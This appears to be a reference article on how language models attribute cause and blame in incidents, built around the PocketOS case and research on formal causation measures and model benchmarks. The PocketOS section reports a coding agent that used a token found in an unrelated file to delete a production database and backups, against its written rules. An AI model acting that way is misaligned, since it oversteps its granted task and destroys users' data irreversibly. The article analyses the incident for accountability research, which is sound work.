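# How AI models attribute causation and responsibility in incidents involving people and AI agents

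## The parties to an AI incident and what it means to hold them responsible

When an AI system contributes to a harm, someone has to work out who caused it and who should answer for it. Law, psychology and accident investigation all faced this problem of attribution long before AI. AI makes it harder because several companies are usually involved in one system, and the system may take steps that none of them ordered. People now also give language models an account of an incident and ask who caused the harm or who is to blame.

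Most incidents involve the same parties. A *developer* builds and trains the model, a *deployer* puts a system built on it into service, and an *operator* directs or supervises that system at the time of the incident. An incident may also involve an *AI agent*, a language model that acts through tools, for instance by running code or changing files. The *incident chain* is the sequence of these parties' acts and omissions.

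### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides car rental firms with software for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the next day.

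The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software that customers never see. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. This required an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system accepted it for every other operation too, including deletion. Within nine seconds, the agent had deleted the production database, which was on the volume, and the backups, which Railway stored on the same volume.

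Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog. Customers who deleted a volume from Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once, with no way to undo it. Railway has since added the same 48-hour window to the API. When Crane wrote his post, he believed that his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, according to *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) in Tom's Hardware, which had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

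| Party | Place in the incident chain | What it did | What it left undone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Developer of the model | Supplied the model | Crane put this question off to a later post |
| Anysphere | Maker of the agent, Cursor | Gave the model tools that run commands; advertised guardrails | Did not block the command |
| PocketOS | Deployer | Gave the agent written safety rules; kept a powerful token where it could read it | Had no recent backup outside Railway |
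| Railway | Host of the data | Carried out an authenticated request | Asked for no confirmation and allowed no undo |
| The agent | AI agent | Used the token to delete the volume | Did not check what the volume held, or ask |

These labels fit the case only loosely. Crane does not say who gave the agent its task, so the operator is unidentified. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic together as developers and PocketOS and Crane as deployers, but includes Railway's API only among the "implicated" systems. The consultant Markus Brinsa argues in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (2026) that "developer" is too blunt a word here, because a model maker, an application company and a corporate customer can each do some of the developing and each control a different part of what the agent does.

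Crane also asked the agent to explain its actions. The agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane treats this reply as testimony, but it is weak testimony. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation, and that agents have a record of telling users what they want to hear. The agent's claim that it never checked the volume may well be true, but it would take a log of its commands to establish that.

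### Causes, and the but-for test

The usual first test of causation is counterfactual. An act is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Many factors pass this test in the PocketOS incident. The volume would not have been deleted without the agent's request. The agent could not have made that request without the token it found in the file, and the token would not have worked if it had covered only web domains. Without the credential mismatch, the agent would have had no reason to look for a token. Had Anthropic never released the model, some other model would have been doing the work and might have behaved differently.

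The answer also depends on which outcome the investigator is asking about. Railway's missing 48-hour window is very probably a but-for cause of the lasting disruption, because with the window PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion within minutes. It is not a but-for cause of the deletion request, which would have gone through the API anyway. An investigator who asks "who caused the incident?" without specifying the outcome will get answers about different outcomes.

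In other cases the test picks out too few causes. Suppose two agents had each sent the same deletion request at the same instant. Neither request passes, since the other would have been enough alone, and the database appears to have vanished uncaused. For this reason Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, prefer a test from legal theory on which a cause need only be a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Each of the two requests passes that one. (Formal definitions of cause go further, and try to measure degrees.)

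Neither test identifies a single cause, and safety researchers doubt that accidents generally have one. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue from disasters such as the Challenger explosion that accidents come from a combination of factors, often with no single root cause, and can happen even when every component meets its specification. Railway's API is a fair example of such a component, since by Abdelwahab's account it had always run any authenticated command and did so in this case.

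### From cause to responsibility, blame and liability

Listing the causes of an incident does little to settle who should answer for the harm. Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish several senses of "responsible". A party may be a cause of the harm, have a role with duties attached, be morally responsible, or be legally liable. Causation is necessary for moral responsibility and for legal liability, but it is not sufficient for either. In their view, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot have moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does, or legal duties, because no legal system counts it as a legal person.

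This reference uses *responsibility* for how far a party is answerable for an outcome, given its control, knowledge and duties, and *blame* for moral criticism of that party after accounting for any excuses and justifications. The two are closer to each other than either is to causation, but they can differ. *Responsibility and blame* defines both words mathematically and gives an example in which a child is responsible for his father's death but not to blame for it, because of what the child could be expected to know.

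*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with a case that shows how causation, responsibility and blame can differ within one chain of command. A general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and leaves the choice to a platoon leader. Workers are cleaning inside building A. The general doesn't know this, but the platoon leader does and orders a strike on A anyway. The soldier who carries out the order also knows. The strike injures the workers. All three people helped cause the injuries. The general had the most authority but knew the least, so he may carry some responsibility and little blame. Only the platoon leader both knew about the workers and was free to choose the other building. The soldier also knew but was acting under orders, and people disagree about how strong an excuse that is.

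Liability has its own conditions. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm within the scope of that duty. A car rental firm that lost its Saturday bookings might think Railway the most blameworthy party, but its negligence claim would fail if Railway owed a duty of care only to its own customers. A contract claim against Railway would probably fail too, because the firm's contract is with PocketOS and contractual duties are rarely owed to third parties. Under strict liability, by contrast, a party can be liable without proof of fault. The agent itself cannot be liable, because liability applies only to people and institutions.

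Ordinary people also seem to judge liability separately from blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), a study of AI-assisted bail decisions, found that participants blamed AI and human advisers to similar degrees when they saw similar causal links between each adviser and the outcome, but their judgments of liability did not follow the same pattern.

### How people get from cause to blame

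The most detailed account of the steps in between is the *path model of blame*, which Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, set out as an ordered series of questions:

1. Did an event or outcome violate a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but they have nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
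4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons leave minimal blame, and bad ones bring the maximum.
5. If it was unintentional, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have done so (capacity)?

The order of the steps matters because the answer at one step determines which questions come next. For example, people who judge that an event was an accident don't go on to weigh the agent's reasons. People may go through the steps deliberately or in an instant, but Malle and colleagues argue that they need to remember their answers, because blame requires *warrant*. Someone can say that an act is just wrong and decline to explain, but a person who blames someone is expected to say why. The theory describes how people judge, which may differ from how they should. Rival theories give the main role to emotion or a wish to blame.

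Most of the public argument about PocketOS fits on the unintentional branch. Railway sold backups as protection against data loss, which is some ground for an obligation to prevent it. Its capacity to do so is hard to deny, because its dashboard already had the safeguard that the API lacked. For PocketOS, the dispute is about capacity. Crane says that nothing warned him what the token could do and that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to one project, or one environment within it, did exist, though he concedes that Railway's token-creation flow "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". Their accounts conflict on environments, but Crane has the stronger case on operations, because apart from a login scheme for third-party apps, none of the options Abdelwahab lists would have produced a key that could change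 domains but not delete data.

The dispute over Cursor is about what it was obliged to do. Crane quotes documentation that promises guardrails against commands that could destroy production systems. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, an opinion column hostile to PocketOS, replies that the documentation promises much less for outside services such as Railway's, where a human must approve each action unless the user turns approval off. The column implies that PocketOS had turned it off, but neither Crane nor Abdelwahab mentions this, so it remains a guess.

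The model is hard to apply clearly to the agent itself. The agent issued the deletion command on purpose, as far as the word applies. According to text it produced later, it guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, so it did not aim to lose production data. Yu and colleagues define intention by the action, so the deletion counts as intentional and the next question is what reasons the agent had. Malle and colleagues ask about the event that violated the norm. If that event is the loss of customers' records, it was unintentional, and the next questions are whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the loss and the capacity to do so. A small change in the wording of a question can therefore change whether the same conduct is treated as intentional. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system has no voluntary choice, the agent should not be blamed in either case.

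### When blame finds nobody, or the wrong person

That last possibility leads to the *responsibility gap*, an idea that Lima and Cha (2020), in *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders*, trace to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. Blame ordinarily requires moral agency, causation, knowledge, freedom and wrongdoing. A system that learns for itself can cause harm by acting in ways its makers and users did not foresee and could not control, in which case these people do not meet the knowledge condition and perhaps not the causal one. The system meets only the causal condition, so no party meets all five.

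The PocketOS incident shows both the appeal of this argument and its limits. Probably nobody at any of the companies could have predicted that the agent would respond to a credential error by deleting a volume, but they did not need to. It is foreseeable that someone or something might misuse a stray key, and ordinary access control would have stopped this agent whatever its reasoning. As Brinsa points out, the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. The argument for a gap is more convincing where no such precaution was available, and the literature is divided on those cases. Porter and colleagues insist that responsibility must be traced back to people and institutions if it is not to be lost. Lima and Cha suggest that societies may come to hold AI systems responsible alongside them.

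Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for the tendency of the nearest human to absorb blame for a system's failure, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. According to Porter and colleagues, this happens because the human's failure to step in is the most visible link in the causal chain, and because that person often has a formal duty to be the last safeguard, even if no one could perform that duty in the time available. The legal counterpart is the *liability sink*, the person who is easiest to sue.

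In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. However, Lima and Cha note that Uber took on the whole duty to remedy the consequences by paying compensation.

Crane is the nearest human in the PocketOS case, and some readers blamed him. One commenter at Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run that command. But Crane doesn't fit the crumple zone idea cleanly, because he had as much time as he wanted to decide where to keep the token, while a safety driver has only a second or two to react. He may not have understood how much the token allowed.

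### What a model reads and what it returns

A model that makes such judgments works from text, and the kind of text limits what it can find. A *vignette* is a short written case in which researchers vary one detail at a time. Yu and colleagues wrote theirs from templates so that they could change, say, an agent's foreknowledge and nothing else. They also included stories rewritten from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. An incident report is messier and usually partisan. From Crane's post alone, a model would conclude that three months of data were gone for good. A log records what an agent did step by step, so a log of the Cursor session would contain the search for the token and the deletion request, but not Crane creating the token or Railway deciding to let its API delete without delay.

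The answer can take several forms, and they are not interchangeable.

| Form | What the model must do | Applied to PocketOS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Grade each party separately | Railway's blame: no, low, medium or high |
| Ranking | Put the parties in order | Is Railway above or below PocketOS? |
| Percentage shares | Divide 100 points among the parties | More for Anysphere means less for someone else |
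| Named step | Identify the agent and the moment of the error | Reading the token, or sending the request |
| Free text | Explain in its own words | A paragraph on what happened and why |

With ratings, every party can be rated highly responsible, which suits a case with many but-for causes. Percentages force a trade-off between parties that may not reflect the facts, since five conditions that were each necessary have no natural division into shares. Rankings don't show how much blame each party receives, so a model can put the parties in the same order as human judges while blaming all of them far more. Yu and colleagues check for this by scoring the exact ratings and the order they imply separately. Naming the responsible step works well when the incident is recorded in a log, but it leaves out any party that never appears there. Only free text can supply the warrant that Malle and colleagues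 say blame requires, but it is the hardest format to score.

Two automated systems have already attributed the cause of the PocketOS incident. The AI Incident Database uses a machine classifier that must choose which entity a report presents as the main cause. For this case it chose "AI" and marked the intent "unintentional". The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) includes an AI-generated free-text explanation, which traces the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database and does not mention the token or Railway.

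## Formal measures of cause and responsibility, and how models do on them

When two agents send the same deletion request at the same instant, neither request passes the but-for test. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The test also gives the wrong answer in cases of *preemption*, where one request takes effect first. Suppose agent A's request deletes the volume, and agent B's arrives a moment later, when nothing is left to delete. A's request destroyed the data, but it fails the test because B's request would have destroyed the data if A had sent nothing.

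In 2001 Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of *actual causation*, meaning the causing of one particular event by another, that was meant to handle both patterns. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. The analyst begins by writing a causal model M, which is a list of variables with equations showing how each depends on the others. Here the variables would record whether each agent sent its request and whether the deletion happened. The analyst can then set any variable by hand and recompute the rest, which answers a "what if" question. An event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ, in background circumstances u, if three conditions hold:

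1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables W such that, with W held at the values w it actually had, changing X to another value x′ prevents φ. In symbols:

$$(M, u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$$

3. X contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

If W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) explains the idea informally as one event causing another if it is a but-for cause of the other conditional on some suitable further fact. In the preemption case, that fact is that B's request deleted nothing. If we hold that fact fixed and remove A's request, the volume survives, so A's request is a cause. No such fact makes B's request a but-for cause, so B's request is not a cause.

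The 2001 and 2015 definitions treat simultaneous requests differently. Under the 2001 definition, the analyst can hold the other variables fixed or, within limits, change them. If B's request is removed, the outcome depends on A's, and vice versa, so each request is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, the analyst can only hold other variables at their actual values, so neither request is a cause by itself. The two together are the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern considers this an advantage because the definition now distinguishes outcomes that needed both acts from outcomes that either act alone would have produced. He also concedes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes.

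Porter and colleagues prefer to test whether a factor is a necessary element of a sufficient set, which is closely related to the Halpern–Pearl definition. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which one version of the test agrees with that definition, and *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists later definitions built directly on the test.

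### Degrees of responsibility and blame

An all-or-nothing definition of cause makes every voter in an 11–0 election as much a cause of the result as every winning voter in a 6–5 one. To fix this, *Responsibility and blame*, by Hana Chockler and Halpern, defines a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the party's act decisive. A party that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning voter is already decisive and scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

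If a deletion needs both an exposed token (T) and an agent's command (C), the equation is D = min(T, C), and all three variables equal 1. Setting T to 0 stops the deletion with no other change, so k = 0 and the party that exposed the token scores 1. The agent that sent the command also scores 1, for the same reason. If two agents each send a command, either of which is enough to cause the deletion, the equation is D = max(A, B). Setting A to 0 stops the deletion only if B is also set to 0. That is one other change, so k = 1 and each agent scores 1/2.

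| Case | But-for causes | Causes, 2001 version | Causes, 2015 version | Degree of responsibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token and command both needed | Both | Both | Both | 1 each |
| Two commands, each enough, simultaneous | Neither | Each | Only the pair | 1/2 each |
| Two commands, each enough, A's first | Neither | A's | A's | A: 1 or 1/2; B: 0 |

A's score in the last row is either 1 or 1/2, depending on a modelling choice. It is 1 if the analyst may hold fixed that B's request deleted nothing, which means imagining a valid request that fails on an intact volume. If the analyst rules this out as unreasonable, A's score is 1/2.

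These scores need not add up to 1. In the PocketOS incident, the exposed token, the agent's request and Railway's acceptance of it were all but-for causes of the deletion, so all three score 1 and the measure can't rank them. The measure is more useful when causes are redundant. If one operator's instruction had set off both agents, the instruction would score 1, because neither agent would have acted without it, and each agent would score 1/2.

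There is some evidence that people judge this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The Chockler–Halpern measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility better than a simple counterfactual model did, or one based on how far off each player's count was. (Other psychological models start from effort and force.)

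Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame brings in what the party knew before acting. It is the party's expected responsibility across the situations it considered possible:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{responsibility in } s$$

Suppose an engineer leaves a token in a file and thinks there is a 2% chance that something will find it and use it to delete data. If the data is then deleted and the engineer's degree of responsibility is 1, the degree of blame given that belief is still only 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If a careful engineer would have put the chance at 30%, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.30. Chockler and Halpern make the same point with a doctor who doesn't know a drug's side effects. His blame is zero given his actual beliefs and high given the beliefs he should have had, and a lawyer's job is to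 persuade the court which beliefs to use. The argument over whether Crane could have known what his token allowed is also about which beliefs to use.

Their "blame" is narrower than moral blame because they deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the party. The formulas also don't settle every legal case. Halpern imagines two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies are causes. If 80 are enough, only the larger polluter is a cause under the 2015 definition, but the law would typically treat the smaller one as a contributing cause. He suggests handling that case with degrees of blame.

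### Systems in which a human can step in

Some researchers have adapted this work to teams of people and AI systems. One proposal divides blame by the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each member adds to a group's result. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that this may give more of the blame to whoever contributes more to a task. Applied to the deletion itself, the Shapley value also fails to distinguish a deletion that needed both acts from one that either act alone would have caused, because it gives each party 1/2 in both cases.

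They measure blameworthiness as added risk. An action a is blameworthy, compared with an alternative a′, by the amount it raises the probability of the bad outcome:

$$\delta(a, a') = \max\{0,\; P(\varphi \mid a) - P(\varphi \mid a')\}$$

If people working alone get 4% of decisions wrong, and a system that consults them only when it is unsure gets 7% wrong, introducing the system has a blameworthiness of 0.03. This score is lower if the system also makes decisions cheaper.

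For a single bad outcome, Qi and colleagues ask whether it would have happened had humans made the decision alone. If not, the outcome was avoidable, and the AI and the designer of the mechanism that flags cases for human review are responsible. If it would have happened anyway, the human reviewer is responsible if the AI flagged the case, and the AI and the mechanism's designer are responsible if it did not. This last rule holds the AI responsible even though flagging the case would not have changed the outcome. They accept this because their standard is that AI systems should consider asking for help whenever it might reduce the risk.

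A competent engineer working alone would probably not have deleted PocketOS's volume, so the framework would assign the loss to the agent and to the designer of Cursor's approval step. It does not cover Railway or the person who left the token in the file. The rule for flagged cases is also harsh, because it makes the reviewer responsible however little time or information they had, and this is how a moral crumple zone arises.

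### How models answer causal questions

Every measure above depends on reasoning correctly about what would have happened otherwise, and older models could fail at this while answering ordinary questions well. González and Nori (2024), in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, asked models whether numbers were divisible by six, directly and in a counterfactual form. GPT-3.5 Turbo was almost perfect on the direct questions but wrong on more than a quarter of the counterfactual ones. GPT-4 had a low error rate on both.

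For stories about harm, a model's answers can often be compared only with human opinion. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 144 causal stories and 62 moral ones from 24 cognitive science papers, and gathered 25 yes-or-no answers to each. Experts marked the factors present in each story, such as whether someone broke a norm or whether the harm was avoidable. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy climbs on, although he is not allowed to, and it breaks. Most people say that Billy caused it to break, although it would not have broken without the weight of both children.

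The researchers sorted the human answers into yes, no and ambiguous, and checked how often each model's answer matched. GPT-4's answers matched on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. Those of RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model, matched on 34.0% of the causal stories, about the rate expected from guessing.

Nie and colleagues then estimated each factor's effect on the answers by comparing the average chance of a "yes" in stories with and without it. The stories came from many different experiments, so some of each difference may be due to other features. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. This effect was larger in OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and absent in several smaller models. People also gave more weight to broken rules than to merely unusual events. GPT-4 and Claude v1 did the same, but text-davinci-003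 and ChatGPT did the opposite. Misreading doesn't seem to explain why the stronger models disagreed with people. In ten causal stories where GPT-4's answer differed from people's, its explanations never misstated the facts.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) reused 142 of the causal stories for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a benchmark of general reasoning. They told the model to give the answer most people would give, or to reply "ambiguous" if people would split roughly evenly. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 45% correctly, while guessing would get 33%.

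| Correct answer | Stories | Gemini 2.0 Flash's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 48 | 10 |
| No | 49 | 24 |
| Ambiguous | 45 | 44 |

The model's total is low mostly because of the ambiguous stories. It was right on 65% of the other 97. The one ambiguous story it got right is a case of overdetermination. Billy and a colleague arrive together and set off a motion detector that either of them alone would have triggered, and 15 of the 25 raters said that Billy caused it to go off. The model used the but-for test, reasoning that the detector would have gone off without Billy and that the question therefore had no definite answer. It did not estimate how people would vote.

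Gemini's errors also tend to involve identifying causes that people reject. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same tendency in GPT models that Gao and colleagues tested in 2023. A model with this bias would give an investigator too many possible causes.

The benchmark has another 58 questions about necessary and sufficient causes, where logic is supposed to settle the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash got 71% of these right. When it was wrong, it had usually recalled the definitions correctly but misread a causal link in the story or drew the wrong conclusion from sound steps. People find such questions hard too. Three experts in causal reasoning revised the questions and changed six of the original answers. One of the six questions asked whether Alice's order was necessary for a window to break when Bob had given the same order, and the experts changed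 the answer from yes to no.

These results are from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the 45% score does not show how well current systems would do. The more informative result is that extra reasoning did not help at the time. On the two sets of questions together, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 54%, the same as GPT-4o, even though it scored 90% on a counting task where GPT-4o scored 6.5%. Written reasoning can help on more abstract problems. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) compares models' and people's estimates of probabilities in small causal systems. Step-by-step prompting brought the less human-like models closer to people, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85. Those problems leave much less room for disagreement about who broke a rule.

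### Joining a model to the theory

A theory of causation might help models if reasoning alone doesn't. *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-stage method called HCR-Reasoner. The model first lists the events in a story, whether each happened and in what order. It then judges whether each candidate was an actual cause in Halpern and Pearl's sense, whether it was necessary or sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. Finally, fixed rules turn those judgments into a yes or no answer about whether the candidate caused the outcome. An event that is not an actual cause gets a no. If several causes were each sufficient, the earliest gets a yes, and norms and intentions decide between causes that happened at the same time. If several were needed together, a cause that broke a norm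 or was intended gets a yes.

The researchers tested this on 1,093 cases, most of them GPT-4o's rewrites of earlier stories.

| Model | Asked directly | With HCR-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1% | 69.7% |

Telling the models to think step by step did not consistently improve their results. Four people who tried 100 of the cases averaged 65.75%, but this doesn't show that the models judge causation better than people do. The correct answer is whatever the majority said in earlier experiments, so anyone who sides with a reasonable minority loses marks.

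The gains are also easier to get than they look, because Zhang and colleagues checked the rewritten cases with the same rules that HCR-Reasoner uses, and every case passed. A model that fills in the factors correctly will therefore get those cases right. The results show that models can supply much of what the rules need, but not that the rules would work on a real incident. In a statistical analysis of which factors drove accuracy, GPT-4 also seemed not to use the theory as intended, relying on whether a cause was necessary and making little use of whether it was an actual cause.

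### Broken norms

Kazemi and colleagues count one answer from Gemini 2.0 Flash as an error, though it may have been correct. In the scenario, a company's computer deletes some dangerous spam emails if two people are logged in at once. Company policy allows only Alice to log in during the morning, but Zoe logs in then too, and the emails are deleted. Asked whether Alice caused the deletion, Gemini answered yes, because the deletion required both logins. Kazemi and colleagues call this a failure to grasp that people tend to name the rule-breaker, Zoe, and not Alice. Their example is doubtful because the answer key printed beside it is also "yes". But that tendency is well established, and Nie and colleagues found it in their human data.

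Ignoring the effect is a mistake if the task is to predict what most people would say, but the model's answer is correct as a judgment of causation under every definition in this section. Both logins were but-for causes, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1.

In a 2008 paper, Halpern concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations", and he added a theory of what is normal. In his later work with Christopher Hitchcock, a counterfactual situation counts only if it is at least as normal as what really happened. A morning on which Zoe obeys the policy easily qualifies. However, Halpern's 2015 definition handles many of the difficult cases without considering what is normal. In one, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned. The antidote is a cause of the drinker's survival under the 2001 definition, but not under the 2015 one.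 Some cases still need normality, but the argument for building it into every causal judgment is weaker than it was in 2008.

Separating causes from broken norms is useful in incidents like PocketOS, where the agent broke its written rules and Railway's API worked as it always had. A judge who treats rule-breaking as more causal will name the agent and may overlook the API, which was among the easiest things to fix. If the same judge then assigns blame, the broken rule counts twice. The judge also has to choose which norm to apply. Deleting without confirmation was normal for Railway's API but abnormal by the standard of Railway's own dashboard, and a single verdict on "the cause" would not show which standard the model had used. A model could instead list the causes and the broken norms separately, as HCR-Reasoner does in its second stage before its rules merge them into one answer.

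## How models weigh contribution, effort, intention and duty

After listing the causes of an incident and the rules each party broke, a judge still has to decide how much each one counts. People consider what a party did, what it could have done, whether it acted on purpose, what it knew, and whether preventing the harm was its job. Researchers have studied how language models combine these factors, using a very simple game and more than a thousand short stories.

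### Force and effort in a lifting game

In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength S, the most force they can exert, and an effort E, the fraction of that strength they use. Each exerts a force F = E × S, and the lift succeeds if their combined force is at least the weight of the box, W. The model receives all these numbers and the outcome, and rates from 0 to 10 how much blame one contestant deserves for a failure, or how much credit for a success.

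In each of the 55 scenarios, the contestants had the same strength, effort or force, which helps to separate the three as explanations. The researchers gave the scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, and took the human ratings from earlier experiments. They then checked which of seven formulas from psychology (called cognitive models in the paper) best predicted each set of ratings.

| Formula | Blame after a failure rises with |
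| --- | --- |
| Force | The gap between the contestant's force and the maximum, F_max − F |
| Strength | The contestant's strength, S |
| Effort | The effort not made, 1 − E |
| Own counterfactual | P, the chance that the contestant could have changed the outcome |
| Partner's counterfactual | 1 − P for the partner |
| Both counterfactuals | The average of the two counterfactual formulas |
| Ensemble | The average of "effort" and "both counterfactuals" |

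For a failed lift, P is the share of higher effort levels, in steps of 0.01, at which the team would have succeeded if the partner had done exactly the same as before:

$$P_a = \Pr(E'_a S_a + F_b \ge W), \qquad E'_a \in (E_a, 1]$$

Suppose A has strength 4 and makes 75% effort, B has strength 10 and makes 30% effort, and the box weighs 7. Each exerts a force of 3, so together they fall short by 1.

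1. Force: the maximum is 10, so each contestant scores 10 − 3 = 7. The force formula blames them equally.
2. Effort: A scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and B scores 1 − 0.30 = 0.70.
3. Chance of changing the outcome: with B supplying 3, A would have needed a force of 4, which takes full effort. That is one of the 25 levels from 0.76 to 1.00, so P is 1/25 = 0.04 for A. B also needed a force of 4, which takes only 40% effort. That covers 61 of the 70 levels from 0.31 to 1.00, so P is 61/70 = 0.871 for B.
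4. Both counterfactuals: A scores (0.04 + 1 − 0.871)/2 = 0.084 and B scores (0.871 + 1 − 0.04)/2 = 0.916.
5. Ensemble: A scores (0.25 + 0.084)/2 = 0.17 and B scores (0.70 + 0.916)/2 = 0.81.

The ensemble formula gives B almost five times as much blame as A, because B was hardly trying and could easily have saved the lift.

People's judgments of failures correlated strongly with the ensemble formula's predictions (r = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match). GPT-4's ratings fitted the force formula best (r = 0.71). When two contestants had exerted equal force, as in the example, the language models assigned them about equal blame, while people blamed the stronger one, who had tried less. When both had made the same effort, people blamed them about equally, but GPT-4o and GPT-4 assigned more blame to the weaker one.

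Many incidents involve a party like B, which did little but could easily have prevented the harm. Railway is one example, because its dashboard already had a 48-hour undo window. If models judged incidents the way they judged these lifts, they would give such a party less blame than people would. This is an extrapolation, because contributions to a real incident have no common unit like force, and nobody records each party's effort as a percentage.

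### Why models and people differ on failures

*Actual or counterfactual?* (2025), by the same researchers, extended the test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings and the force and ensemble formulas.

| Model | Failures: force | Failures: ensemble | Successes: force | Successes: ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
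| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

On failures, force was the best-fitting of the seven formulas for seven of the ten models. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B instead tended to blame whoever had done more, as if assigning credit. Within each family, larger models' judgments of failures were closer to people's, but most were still closest to force. On successes, even the small models agreed well with people.

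Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at imagining how a failure could have been a success than the reverse. The formulas allow a simpler explanation. If a lift fails by a shortfall d, or succeeds with a surplus s, the contestant's chance of changing the outcome is roughly:

$$P_{\text{failure}} \approx 1 - \frac{d}{S - F}, \qquad P_{\text{success}} \approx 1 - \frac{s}{F}$$

(or zero, where these come out negative). After a failure, P depends on unused strength, S − F, which is not in the force formula. After a success, P rises with force, so the force and counterfactual formulas tend to rank the same contestant higher. A judge who looked only at force would therefore agree with people on successes and disagree on failures, without being any worse at one sort of counterfactual. We can't tell from the successes which formula a model is using, though GPT-4o's ratings of them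 fit "both counterfactuals" better than force, at 0.72 against 0.58.

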